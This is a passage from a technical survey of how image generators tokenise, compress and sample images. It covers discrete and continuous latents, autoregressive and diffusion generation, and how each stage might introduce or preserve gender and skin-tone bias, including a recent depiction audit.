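| LlamaGen | Discrete | 8 | 29.4% | 0.40 |
| Open-MAGVIT2 | Discrete | 8 | 40.2% | 0.48 |
| SDXL | Continuous | 8 | 34.2% | 0.42 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | Continuous | 8 | 67.0% | 0.70 |
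| FLUX.1-dev | Continuous | 8 | 75.9% | 0.76 |
| Resizing only | None | – | 93.0% | 0.93 |

The best continuous compressors clearly outperform the discrete ones, but discreteness explains only part of the difference between compressors. Open-MAGVIT2, which is discrete, beats SDXL, which is continuous, on both tests. Of the two tokenisers for LlamaGen, an autoregressive generator, the one that uses four times as many tokens gets about seven times as many words right. The continuous models also differ widely. Stability AI's 2024 paper on Stable Diffusion 3 describes 16 channels per position, against four in SDXL, which probably accounts for much of the improvement.

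Rombach and colleagues' tests support the view that capacity matters most. They scored reconstructions by peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures pixel accuracy in decibels. When the discrete and continuous versions both shrank each side of the image by a factor of eight and had four channels, the discrete one scored 23.1 and the continuous one 24.2. Reducing the discrete version's factor from 16 to 4 had a much larger effect, raising its score from 20.8 to 27.4. Two continuous versions with the same total number of values, one on a coarse grid with 16 channels and the other on a finer grid with four, scored almost the same (24.1 and 24.2).

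Wu, Luo and colleagues added 230,000 text-rich images to the training set of a VQGAN-type tokeniser, which helped much less than lighter compression did. The share of words read correctly rose only from 3.0% to 3.9% with heavy compression and from 26.0% to 27.5% with lighter compression.

### Codebook collapse and current remedies

Discrete tokenisers can also leave much of their codebook unused, a problem called codebook collapse. Training moves only the entries that the quantiser selects, so an entry that starts far from every encoder output may never move. If only 1,024 entries of an 8,192-entry codebook are in use, each token carries at most 10 bits instead of 13. Ramesh and colleagues increased the weight of one term in the loss of DALL-E's compressor, which made it use more of its codebook and improved reconstruction. *Pushing Toward the Simplex Vertices* (2025) proposes another remedy,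 for quantisers that blend entries during training.

In *Knowledge Distillation for Visual Autoregressive Models*, Peruzzo, Bhowmik and colleagues (2026) point out that codebooks often contain several similar entries, so a generator splits its probability among tokens that mean nearly the same thing. They group these entries when training a small model to imitate a larger one.

Newer designs change the quantiser more radically. Wu, Luo and colleagues describe lookup-free quantisation as an alternative to the usual codebook search. It has no learned list of entries. The quantiser rounds each number in the encoder's output to one of a few fixed levels, or in the binary version keeps only its sign. Eighteen signs give 2¹⁸, or 262,144, possible tokens, and none depends on a learned entry that could stop updating during training. UniTok and other designs use several codebooks at each position.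 *CODA* (2025) adapts a pretrained continuous autoencoder to approximate its latents with discrete tokens, which takes little extra training.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee good generation. In *Autoregressive Visual Generation Needs a Prologue*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) attribute this to two-stage training, in which the tokeniser learns to rebuild images but not to make its tokens predictable for a generator. They put 16 extra tokens in front of the usual 256 and train them only to make the rest easier to predict. This roughly halved the FID score, a standard measure of the distance between the statistics of generated and real images, from 21.0 to 10.8, and left reconstruction almost unchanged.

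Semantic tokenisers address the same gap by tying the tokens to the features of a pretrained vision model such as DINO or SigLIP. *DINO-Tok* (2025), for example, has one codebook for meaning and another for texture. Semantic tokenisers could also pick up the pretrained model's associations. SigLIP, like CLIP, learned from captioned images, so a tokeniser built on it might carry over some of the links between occupations and gender that researchers have found in CLIP. This is a guess based on how these tokenisers work, and it would need testing.

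### Discrete does not mean autoregressive

People often equate discrete tokens with autoregressive models and continuous latents with diffusion. The pairing is common, but all four combinations exist:

| | Discrete tokens | Continuous latents or tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | DALL-E, LlamaGen | Autoregression with a diffusion loss |
| Diffusion | VQ-Diffusion | Stable Diffusion, FLUX |

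*Vector Quantized Diffusion Model for Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2021) introduced VQ-Diffusion, which corrupts a grid of discrete tokens and learns to restore them. By contrast, Zhou, Li and Shen (2026), in *Condition Errors Refinement in Autoregressive Image Generation with Diffusion Loss*, build on models that generate an image patch by patch. These models use a small denoising process to produce each patch as continuous numbers instead of choosing it from a codebook, partly to avoid quantisation errors.

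Some systems use both approaches. Rombach and colleagues trained several of their diffusion models with an autoencoder whose codebook lookup happens in the decoder. The diffusion model generates continuous vectors, and the decoder then replaces each one with the nearest codebook entry. These models sometimes generated better images than those with fully continuous latents, even though the autoencoder reconstructed images slightly less well. *DINO-Tok* has a discrete and a continuous version, each with its own generator.

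LlamaGen and Stable Diffusion differ in their compressors as well as their generators. If a comparison found that LlamaGen's faces were less varied, its tokeniser could be responsible.

### Does compression favour some groups?

Compression may reproduce rare content less accurately than common content. Each codebook entry is the average of the patches nearest to it, so common content influences it more. If one entry has to represent the brightness of 90 patches of light skin at 0.8 and 10 patches of dark skin at 0.3, its value is 0.75. The light patches are off by 0.05 and the dark ones by 0.45, so all of the dark patches come out much too light. A second entry would solve the problem, but a small or collapsed codebook may not have one available. A continuous autoencoder has no shared entries, but its capacity is also limited, and it reduces its average error most by reconstructing common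 content accurately.

The most relevant measurements come from image codecs, which compress pictures for storage or transmission. In *Gone With the Bits*, Qiu, Nichani and colleagues (2025) trained nine neural codecs on 64-by-64-pixel pictures of faces and tested them on photographs labelled by race and by features such as skin type and eye shape. By the usual measures, pixel error was almost the same for every racial group. They also trained classifiers to recognise the features and checked how often the classification still matched the label after compression. As the bit rate fell, African faces increasingly came out with lighter skin, while the skin type of other groups was fairly stable. Asian faces lost their eye shape most often.

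Part of this effect came from the classifier. Blurring the original photographs, without compressing them, was enough to make it assign a lighter skin type to more than 30% of African faces. But human annotators' accuracy in identifying the skin type of African faces also dropped, by 32% at the lowest bit rate of about 0.02 bits per pixel.

Balancing the training data by race did not reliably reduce the bias. One balanced dataset reduced it at moderate bit rates, but another didn't help and sometimes made it worse. Even training only on African faces left a skew, possibly because the darkest skin type was a minority within that group. A codec trained only on faces with the darkest skin type reproduced that skin type better, which supports the idea that compressors fit the majority of their training data.

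Codecs with diffusion-based decoders lost the most skin-type information and the one with an adversarial loss lost the least, but for eye shape the order was reversed. We can't infer much from this about diffusion as a way of generating images, because a model that generates images with diffusion may use a different kind of decoder. Stable Diffusion, for example, uses diffusion to produce its latents but decodes them with an ordinary network trained with an adversarial loss.

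Bit rates give only a rough idea of how far these findings apply to image generators. VQGAN, at 0.04 bits per pixel, falls in the range where the codecs did badly. DALL-E (0.20) is in the middle, and Stable Diffusion (about 1) is above all the rates that Qiu and colleagues tested. By this measure, the heavily compressed tokens of early autoregressive models would be the greater risk. But larger pictures contain more redundancy, so the same number of bits per pixel preserves more of a large face than of a small one. The generators' compressors were also trained on general images instead of faces alone, so they would need to be tested directly.

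There is little direct evidence on bias in the compressors used by image generators. *TokBench* covers many of them, but its main face scores are averages over everyone in the dataset. Its text test excluded words with characters that its text-recognition program didn't support, so it can't show whether Arabic or Devanagari, for example, is preserved as well as Latin script. The missing experiment is to pass the same photographs, balanced by skin tone, through a discrete tokeniser and a continuous autoencoder and compare the labels before and after. This would take little compute because it needs no generator.

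Even a large loss of fidelity for one group is different from a change in how often the group appears, but an audit could confuse the two. If a generator depicts dark-skinned people in 20% of its images, and the decoder lightens their skin enough to change the label in 30% of those images, the audit would record 14%. The missing 6 percentage points would look like people the generator had left out, although the decoder had altered their appearance.

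Compression is a much less likely source of occupational stereotypes. The compressors described here don't receive the prompt, so they can't associate the word "nurse" with women. They could pick up a weak link from the picture, such as a uniform next to a blurred face, but gender usually shows in hair, clothing and build, which survive compression better than fine facial detail. Liu and colleagues audited VILA-U, a unified model with discrete tokens, and traced most of its gender bias to the language model, which fits this reasoning.

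## How autoregressive models generate an image

Once the tokeniser has converted the training images into tokens, an autoregressive generator learns a single task, which is to estimate how likely each possible next token is, given the prompt and the tokens so far. This is much like a language model's task.

### Next-token prediction and its loss

For a prompt c and an image of L tokens, z₁ to z_L, Song, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From Broad Exploration to Stable Synthesis*, write the probability of the whole image as a product:

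$$p(z \mid c) = p(z_1 \mid c)\; p(z_2 \mid z_1, c) \cdots p(z_L \mid z_1, \ldots, z_{L-1}, c)$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and every earlier token. The equation is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution and any order of tokens, so writing the problem this way adds no bias. Developers have to choose an order, and most have used raster order, which runs row by row from the top left corner.

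At each position the network gives every codebook entry a probability. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, which adds up how improbable the model found each token of a real image:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{L} \log p_\theta(z_i \mid z_{<i}, c)$$

Here z_{<i} stands for all the tokens before token i. A token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

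This loss is lowest when the model reproduces a skew in its training data exactly. Suppose that at some point 80% of the matching training images continue with token A and 20% with token B, and the model gives A a probability of q. Its average loss is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q is 0.8. The loss is 0.50 there, 0.69 if the model treats the tokens as equally likely, and 0.64 if it exaggerates A to 95%, so training discourages both evening out the skew and amplifying it.

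During training, the network predicts each token from the real earlier tokens, a practice called teacher forcing, but during generation it uses the tokens it has already produced. Peruzzo and colleagues explain that small early errors can therefore compound over hundreds or thousands of steps, and that small models are the least able to recover.

### From prompt to picture in DALL-E and Parti

The original DALL-E used a transformer with 12 billion parameters, which OpenAI trained on 250 million image-text pairs. Ramesh and colleagues describe a process that runs as follows:

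1. Software splits the prompt into at most 256 text tokens, and learned padding tokens fill any unused places.
2. The transformer reads the text tokens and gives each of the 8,192 codebook entries a probability for the top left position.
3. The program picks one entry at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the sequence.
4. The transformer predicts the next position from the text and the image tokens so far, and the cycle repeats until there are 1,024 image tokens.
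5. The tokeniser's decoder converts the 32 by 32 grid into a picture of 256 by 256 pixels.

DALL-E handled text and image as one stream, so it learned to predict the caption as well as the image. OpenAI weighted the text 1/8 in the loss and the image 7/8.

For most of the samples in their paper, Ramesh and colleagues generated 512 candidate images per caption, then used CLIP to select the best matches. An image selected this way is no longer a random draw from p(x|c), and CLIP's own associations, such as the link between "CEO" and pictures of men, could affect the result. If CLIP scored pictures of male CEOs even slightly higher, the top-scoring image might nearly always show a man, even if a fifth of the candidates showed women. Ramesh and colleagues didn't test for this.

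*Scaling Autoregressive Models for Content-Rich Text-to-Image Generation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes Google's Parti. Its encoder reads up to 128 text tokens, and its decoder predicts 1,024 image tokens, each from 8,192 possibilities. In early tests on models with 350 to 750 million parameters, this design produced better images than processing text and image tokens in a single stream. The largest version has 20 billion parameters, most of them in the decoder, and a small additional network enlarges its images to up to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Parti generated 16 candidate images per prompt and ranked them with another image-text model.

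Parti was trained partly on LAION-400M, the dataset in which Girrbach and colleagues found the associations between crime-related captions and particular groups. Parti could therefore have learned these associations, just as a diffusion model trained on the same images could.

### How a skew becomes a choice

Suppose 80% of the images captioned with some job show men and 20% show women. A perfectly trained model will generate men 80% of the time for that job. It samples tokens one after another, and each token changes the probabilities of the later ones, so there is no separate step for choosing gender.

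In raster order, the first tokens usually cover background. If 80% of the people in the training images are men, and a dark workshop appears behind 90% of the men and 40% of the women, the model will start with a dark workshop in 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of its pictures. In those pictures, the chance that the person will be a man rises to 0.72/0.80 = 90%. In the others, it falls to 0.08/0.20 = 40%. The odds shift much further when the model reaches the hair a few rows later. After that, the jaw and shirt vary little, because they nearly always matched the hair in the training images.

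The average over many pictures doesn't move at all. In the example it is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, the same as at the start. More generally, if M means that the finished picture shows a man,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(M \mid z_{\le i}, c)\right] = P(M \mid c)$$

at every step i. Each individual picture drifts towards 0% or 100%, while the batch as a whole stays at 80%. The fact that later tokens follow earlier ones makes each person look coherent, and it does not by itself strengthen the skew.

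Amplification of bias must have another cause, possibly a sampling setting that favours likely tokens or the build-up of errors that Peruzzo and colleagues describe. If the training data include few images of women in a job, the model has had little training in completing a partial image of a woman in that job, and it might revert to the more common kind of image. This is only an inference, because Peruzzo and colleagues measured image quality on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and not who appeared in the images.

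### Generating more than one token at a time

Sequential generation is slow. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAR*, timed Emu3.5-Image, a model with 34 billion parameters, at 512 by 512 pixels. It needed 1,024 steps and about 104 seconds per picture on one Nvidia H20 processor, even with the fastest standard set-up they tried. Doubling the height and width of a picture quadruples the number of tokens. Several designs therefore change what the model predicts at each step:

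| Variant | Output of one step | Steps per image | Training loss | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | One discrete token | 1,024 in the early text-to-image models | Cross-entropy | DALL-E, Parti |
| Next scale | A complete grid of tokens | About 10 | Cross-entropy | VAR, Infinity |
| Masked prediction | Many hidden tokens | A few dozen at most | Cross-entropy on the hidden tokens | MaskGIT, Muse |
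| Continuous tokens | One or more patches, each through a short denoising process | Varies | Error in estimating noise | MAR, Fluid, NextStep-1 |

Next-scale prediction replaces raster order with an order from coarse to fine. Tian, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Autoregressive Modeling*, introduced it with VAR, whose tokeniser encodes a picture as a series of grids. The first grid, r₁, is a single token, and each later one is larger and records what the smaller grids left out. The model predicts one complete grid at a time:

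$$p(r_1, \ldots, r_K) = \prod_{k=1}^{K} p(r_k \mid r_1, \ldots, r_{k-1})$$

The model generates all the tokens within a grid in parallel. Tian and colleagues calculate that this cuts the computation for an image of n by n tokens from the order of n⁶ to n⁴. They get n⁶ by assuming that a raster-order model recomputes everything at every step. Real systems store earlier results, which reduces raster-order computation to about n⁴ too, so in practice the main saving is in the number of steps.

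Using fewer steps does not make a model proportionally faster. In the FlashAR tests, a VAR model used 10 steps where a similar-sized LlamaGen model used 256, but it produced only 2.7 times as many images per second. *Learning to Expand Images for Efficient Visual Autoregressive Modeling* (2025) points to the extra computation and memory needed for all the intermediate grids. VAR generates images from ImageNet class labels. Infinity, a later model, applies the method to text prompts and predicts each token as a string of bits.

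Masked prediction drops the fixed order. During training, a random selection of tokens is hidden, and the network predicts them from the visible ones on every side. Google's MaskGIT starts a new picture with every token hidden. In each round, the network predicts all the hidden tokens at once, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and hides the rest again. Muse, also from Google, scales this method up to 3 billion parameters and takes text prompts. Keeping the most confident predictions first might favour the majority's appearance over the minority's, but this is a guess based on how the algorithm works.

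Both designs require training a new model. FlashAR instead adapts an existing raster-order model, which already predicts the token to the right of each token. It adds a second branch that predicts the token below, and a small network that sets the weight of each prediction at each position. Every token then depends only on its neighbours above and to the left, so the model can generate a whole diagonal of the grid at once. A 32 by 32 grid has 32 + 32 − 1 = 63 diagonals. After extra training on about 0.05% as many tokens as the original model had seen, Emu3.5-Image took 8 seconds per picture instead of 104. The same change cut GLM-Image's time from 110 seconds to 9.

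Other methods speed up generation without changing the order of the tokens. Speculative decoding quickly drafts several tokens and has the full model check them together, though the FlashAR paper describes the gains as usually marginal. Peruzzo and colleagues train smaller models to imitate larger ones, so each step takes less computation.

When a model picks several tokens in parallel, its choice of one can't depend on its choice of another, so parts of a person in the picture may not match. If the model independently picks two patches of hair, each with an 80% chance of being short and a 20% chance of being long, one will be short and the other long 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. VAR's first grid avoids this problem because it has only one token, which every later grid can use.

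On GenEval, which tests whether images match their prompts, the version of Emu3.5-Image adapted for faster generation scored 80.2, against 80.5 for the original. Although the average barely changed, the score for giving the right colour to the right object fell from 70 to 64, and the score for positions rose from 73 to 80. GenEval doesn't count men and women, so these results can't show whether the speed-up changed who appears in the images.

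### Continuous tokens

A model that predicts from a codebook can list the probability of every entry, but this is impossible when tokens are continuous, meaning each is a vector of real numbers. In models such as MAR, the transformer instead produces a condition cᵢ for patch i, based on the prompt and the patches so far. A small network, the diffusion head, then starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by cᵢ, to produce the patch's token. That token goes back into the transformer, which computes the condition for the next patch. Fluid also uses continuous tokens and compares different generation orders, and NextStep-1 extends the approach to 14 billion parameters.

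An ordinary diffusion model applies one fixed condition, the prompt, to the whole image, whereas an autoregressive model with a diffusion loss updates the condition with every patch. Zhou and colleagues argue that this repeated updating is an advantage. They prove that the condition's influence falls exponentially towards a stable level as patches accumulate, but the proof assumes that the condition changes according to a simple linear rule. They also acknowledge that irrelevant information builds up in the condition, and propose a correction.

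A skew in an early patch can affect later ones, as it can with discrete tokens. The randomness comes from the noise for each patch instead of a draw from a list, but an early patch that looks like a man's short hair still changes what the model conditions on for every later patch.

### When the picture commits to a gender

No published study appears to have measured at which token or scale an autoregressive model determines the gender of a person in the image. There is good evidence on when it determines other properties of the image, mostly from next-scale models.

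In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced how strongly each position in each grid draws on particular words in the prompt. They then tested whether those positions matter by changing the text supplied to the most responsive ones. When they replaced "The Batman walking in a snowy forest" with "a person walking in a snowy forest" at those positions, Batman disappeared while most of the scene stayed. They report that 94.7% of the concept signals they targeted fell in the first two of ten scales.

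Four other studies agree that the early scales matter most:

- *SACE* (2026) tracked attention to words in the prompt, including "girl", and concluded that the model fixes the meaning of an image at the first scale and adds detail later.
- *FasterVAR* (2025) found that an image's meaning stabilises before its structure does.
- *TTS-VAR* (2025) reports rough outlines from scale 2 and a structure close to the final one by scale 5.
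- In *Diversity Has Always Been There in Your Visual Autoregressive Models* (2025), blanking out a token at a late scale left both the structure and the meaning intact, while one pivotal token at the early scales largely governed how varied the images were.

A next-scale model plausibly also commits to a gender within its first few scales, but the tracing studies follow things that the prompt names. A neutral prompt such as "a photo of a nurse" doesn't name a gender, so the random draws have to determine it, and this could happen later than the choice to draw a nurse. *Kingfisher* (2026) adds that the early scales mix object identity with shape, colour, background and lighting. If gender is part of that mixture, it would be hard to change without altering the rest of the scene.

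There is less evidence for models that generate one token after another. When Zheng and colleagues kept their 16 extra opening tokens fixed and generated the rest of the image repeatedly, the viewpoint, composition and colours stayed much the same. Even with a standard tokeniser, a simple classifier that saw only the first 16 tokens named the correct ImageNet class 24% of the time, so those tokens contain a good deal of information about the whole picture. However, ImageNet's classes are mostly animals and objects.

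A researcher could easily test when a model determines the apparent gender of a person in an image. They would generate a picture from a neutral prompt, keep the first k tokens or scales, regenerate the rest 100 times, and count how often the apparent gender stays the same. Repeating this for each k would show where the odds jump from the model's average to near certainty, and where a correction would have to act.

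### One model for text and images

Unified multimodal models generate both text and images as sequences of tokens. In Emu3, one transformer predicts the next token, whether it represents part of a word or part of an image. Janus-Pro also passes text and images through one language model, but it uses separate visual encoders for interpreting images and generating them. The earlier DALL-E also combined text and image tokens, but it learned language only from captions. A model built on a general language model has also trained on large amounts of text without pictures.

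The model can therefore write text before it generates an image. Song and colleagues had Janus-Pro write out its reasoning about a prompt and then generate the image tokens. Images that followed the same reasoning received similar quality scores, and some reasoning repeatedly led to worse images. If the reasoning for "a nurse" mentions "a woman in blue scrubs", the gender is fixed before the first image token, and any gender skew would come from the written reasoning. Song and colleagues measured quality and did not look at gender.

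A shared model could also carry associations from text into images without generating any text that states them. Its training text includes many sentences in which a nurse is "she", which may bring its internal representation of "nurse" closer to that of "woman". Because the same layers later predict image tokens, this closeness could raise the probability of tokens typical of images of women, even if half the nurses in the training images were men.

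The training loss counteracts associations the model learned from text. With enough pictures of nurses, cross-entropy is lowest when the model matches the share of women in those pictures, regardless of what it learned from text. Text associations should therefore matter most when there are few relevant pictures, as with rare occupations, or when the prompt is unlike any training caption.

Indirect evidence from Parti suggests that learning to generate images partly overwrites what a text encoder has learned from text. Yu and colleagues first trained Parti's encoder on ordinary web text and on image-text pairs. It then did about as well as BERT, a well-known language model, on a set of language tests. Its scores fell after they trained the whole system to generate images, and the earlier training had improved the image loss only marginally. Unified models may retain more of what they learn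 from text if their developers keep training them on text alongside images.

Studies of models that interpret images suggest that associations from text can persist when the models are given pictures. *Melange* (2026) asked such models questions designed to reveal stereotypes, with and without images. Their answers agreed with the stereotype less when images were included (an average of 0.73, against 0.85 for text alone), but the tendency did not reverse.

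*Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaces a model's internal activations at one layer and measures how much the gender bias changes. In InstructBLIP, when only gender and occupation varied, replacements in the last language layer tested had an effect of −0.27, compared with −0.03 in the vision encoder. When skin tone also varied, the two effects were much closer (−0.19 and −0.16). The relative size of the language and vision effects therefore depends on what the test varies, and neither study shows what happens when a model generates an image.

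Liu and colleagues found that most of VILA-U's gender bias in image generation lies in its language model. This doesn't establish where the bias came from, because the language model was also trained on image tokens and may have learned the stereotype from pictures.

To separate bias learned from text from bias learned from images, a developer could train two copies of a unified model on the same images, starting one from a language model trained on ordinary text and the other from one trained on text with the genders swapped. Any consistent difference between their pictures of nurses would have to come from the text. A smaller experiment would use two invented jobs. The developer would add sentences to the training data that describe the holders of one job as women and the holders of the other as men, but no pictures of either, and then ask the model for a photo of a person in each job.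 If the first prompt gave mostly women and the second mostly men, the model would have carried an association from text into images.

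## How diffusion models generate an image

A diffusion model generates a picture by repeatedly estimating the noise in it and removing a little.

### Adding noise and removing it

*Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2020) set out the version on which most later systems build. To make a training example, software takes a real image x₀, draws random noise ε of the same size, picks a step t at random and mixes the two:

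$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

ᾱ_t is the product α₁α₂…α_t, where each α is slightly below 1 and 1 − α is the variance of the noise added at that step. It falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. When ᾱ_t is 0.81, the mixture is 0.9 times the image plus 0.44 times the noise, and a person in the image is still easy to make out. When ᾱ_t is 0.01, the mixture is 0.1 times the image plus 0.995 times the noise.

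The network ε_θ receives the noisy image, the step number and the prompt c. Training minimises the squared difference between the true noise and the network's estimate, averaged over images, noise and steps:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\left\|\epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\right\|^2\right]$$

This loss comes from maximum likelihood, as cross-entropy does. Calculating p(x|c) directly is impractical for a diffusion model, so the loss is derived from a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Most terms of the bound equal the squared error above multiplied by a weight that depends on t. The 2020 paper dropped the weights, so nearly clean images count for less and very noisy ones count for more. According to *Improved Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2021), this produced much better images than training on the bound.

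To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise and repeats one step:

$$b_t = \frac{1-\alpha_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}, \qquad x_{t-1} = \frac{x_t - b_t\,\hat\epsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sigma_t z$$

Here ε̂ is the network's noise estimate, and b_t sets how much of it the step removes. Dividing by √α_t restores the scale. The last term adds a little fresh noise z of strength σ_t, except at the final step, where z is zero. Some samplers leave out the fresh noise.

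The estimated noise also gives a guess at the finished picture:

$$\hat{x}_0 = \left(x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\hat\epsilon\right) \big/ \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$$

*A Theoretical Perspective on DDPM* (2026) shows that training a network to minimise the error in its noise prediction also minimises the error in its guess at the clean image. Because the error is squared, the best guess is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, and in the first steps of generation that average is blurry.

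### From a blend to one person

Suppose that a single number captures the visible difference between men and women in pictures of some job, +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and that 80% of the training images show men. When x_t is almost pure noise, the best guess at the clean value is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6, a blend that matches nobody. Now suppose the noisy value is −0.5, which leans towards a woman. Bayes' rule gives very different odds at different stages:

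| ᾱ_t | Strength of the image in the mixture | Chance that the person is a man |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 78% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 49% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.03% |

Early on, the lean is probably noise and barely shifts the probability from 80%. Later, the same value is almost conclusive, and the remaining steps fill in the details of a woman. As with tokens, the probability for each picture moves towards 0% or 100%, while the average over many pictures stays at 80%, provided the network's estimates are exact.

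If the sampler adds fresh noise, the outcome is undecided until one result becomes much more likely than the others. Without fresh noise, the starting noise determines the whole picture, as *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) illustrates with a two-class example. In this case, 80% of starting points lead to an image of a man.

### How the prompt reaches the image

Latent diffusion uses the same equations with the compressed latent z in place of the image x. Rombach and colleagues feed in the prompt through cross-attention, which connects every position in the latent grid to every token of the text:

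$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

$$Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t), \quad K = W_K\,\tau(c), \quad V = W_V\,\tau(c)$$

Here φ(z_t) is the network's internal features of the noisy latent, τ(c) is the text encoder's vectors, d is the length of a query or key, and the three W's are learned matrices. Each grid position has a query, and each text token has a key and a value. The match between a query and a key gives a score, and the softmax turns each position's scores into weights that add up to 1. The position then receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. If the only tokens were "nurse" and "photo", and a position scored 3 for "nurse" and 1 for "photo", "nurse" would get 88% of the weight. Any association with women in the value for "nurse" would reach every position that draws on it.

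*BIASMAP* (Chakraborty, Faklaris et al., 2025) uses these weights to look for links between gender and occupation in Stable Diffusion. It adds up the weights for a word over all layers and steps to map where the word acts. The method also works for a gender word that the prompt doesn't contain. It then takes the strongest areas of the gender and occupation maps and divides their overlap by their combined area. A large overlap is weak evidence of a stereotype, because gender and occupation both show on a person's body and clothes, so the two maps would overlap even in an unbiased model.

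### Diffusion transformers and flow matching

Early versions of Stable Diffusion used a U-Net, a network that shrinks the grid to process the overall arrangement and then expands it again, with shortcuts that carry detail across. SDXL's U-Net was three times as large as those of earlier versions, mainly because SDXL added more attention blocks and a second text encoder (Podell et al., *SDXL*, 2023).

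Newer models have replaced the U-Net with a diffusion transformer, which cuts the latent grid into patches and treats them as a sequence, much as an autoregressive transformer does, but updates all the patches together at every step. PixArt-Σ still brings in the text through cross-attention, while Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use MM-DiT, in which text and image tokens exchange information in both directions. Lumina-Image 2.0 puts text and image tokens into one sequence, and *Z-Image* (2025) also describes a single-stream model. *oboro* (2025) says that using a single sequence avoids the "biases of cross-attention", but this claim is about architecture and isn't based on any measurement of social bias.

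Many of these transformers train by flow matching, which *NanoFLUX* (2026) sets out for the FLUX models. Time t now runs from 0 (a clean image) to 1 (pure noise), along a straight line:

$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - x_0$$

The network f learns to predict the velocity v, the direction from image to noise, by minimising the average squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|v - f(x_t,t,c)\right\|^2\right]$$

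To generate an image, the model starts from noise and takes small steps against the predicted velocity. The path still bends because the network predicts the average velocity over all the images that could have produced the noisy input.

Predicting velocity instead of noise has a limited effect on bias. Subtracting t times the velocity from x_t gives the clean image, so a velocity estimate contains the same information as a noise estimate. The two losses weight noise levels differently. Newer systems such as Black Forest Labs' FLUX.2 (2025) appear to have kept flow matching, and the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) cites several methods for tuning flow-matching models.

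### Why layout comes before detail

Noise hides small features sooner than large ones. Suppose the noise is ten times as strong as the difference in brightness between a figure and the background. Averaged over the figure's 10,000 pixels, the noise shrinks by a factor of 100, to a tenth of that difference, so the figure's position is clear. Averaged over the four pixels of a highlight in the eye, the noise is still five times the difference and hides the highlight. Generation goes from more noise to less, so the model places the figure in the early steps and forms the eyes later.

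A stereotype about what people do with their bodies should therefore form earlier than one about their expressions. The POSE audit by Chakraborty and colleagues tested this in November 2026.

### The POSE audit: men working, women posing

The audit covers four diffusion models and 20 occupations, from electricians (2.9% women in the US workforce) to hairdressers (92.1%). Each pair of prompts asked for realistic photographs of a man and a woman working in the same job, and both images started from the same noise. The researchers used 50 pairs per occupation to find differences between the images. They used another 50 per occupation, a total of 1,000 per model, to test their remedy, which changes what the early steps follow.

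Earlier audits of depiction chose their cues in advance, such as smiling or clothing. POSE builds its list from the images:

1. A vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, describes each image under eight headings: activity, gaze, expression, body, framing, attire, grooming and objects.
2. Software groups similar phrases into concepts and keeps those that appear in at least 8% of one gender's images of a job.
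3. The researchers freeze the list, which has 533 to 599 concepts per model, before they compare men with women.
4. Gemini answers yes or no for every concept in every image. Separate programs detect held objects, measure head position and estimate age.

They then sort the concepts into structure (activity, gaze, body, framing and objects) and presentation (expression, clothes and jewellery). Hair length, facial hair and cosmetics don't count. For each occupation, the researchers work out how women differ from men in the other 19 and score each image by how far it lies in that direction. This prevents an occupation from defining its own stereotype. The table gives the average gap between the woman's and the man's scores, in standard deviations, where 0 means that the model depicts them alike:

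| Model | Denoising network | Structure gap | Presentation gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | U-Net | 0.42 | 1.15 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | MM-DiT | 0.61 | 1.42 |
| FLUX.1-dev | MM-DiT | 0.56 | 1.47 |
| PixArt-Σ | Transformer with cross-attention | 0.83 | 1.59 |

In all four models, the men were more often performing a task or looking down at their work, while the women were more often idle, posing or framed as in a portrait. Men tended to have the tools of the job, such as the hose, the mop and the gavel, as well as watches and glasses that the prompt did not require. Women smiled more. Each overall gap had the same direction in every model, but the occupations with the largest gaps differed (the rank correlations between models were only 0.04 to 0.45). The U-Net had the smallest gaps, but the models also differ in training data, text encoder and size, so the table can't show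 that transformers cause depiction bias.

The structure gap tended to be larger in jobs with fewer women, significantly so in three of the four models. Even so, PixArt-Σ showed the man doing the work in 18 of the 20 occupations. Women also looked younger than men in 79 of the 80 combinations of model and occupation, by an average of 1.8 to 9.1 years depending on the model. PixArt-Σ's female janitors looked almost 24 years younger than its male ones.

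Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that the posture gap comes from the job, since it disappears in portraits of men and women with no occupation. But people in those portraits have no task to perform, so the gaps in working and posing are zero by construction, as the researchers acknowledge in their supplement. Head position is better evidence, because it could have differed in plain portraits and did not.

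The direction of the gaps is more certain than their size. When a second model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, answered the same questions about a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5 images, every main gap had the same direction as in Gemini's answers. But the gap in performing a task was 19 percentage points by Claude's answers and 6 by Gemini's. No human annotators checked the labels. The audit also used a single prompt template, two genders and one person per picture, and included no autoregressive model.

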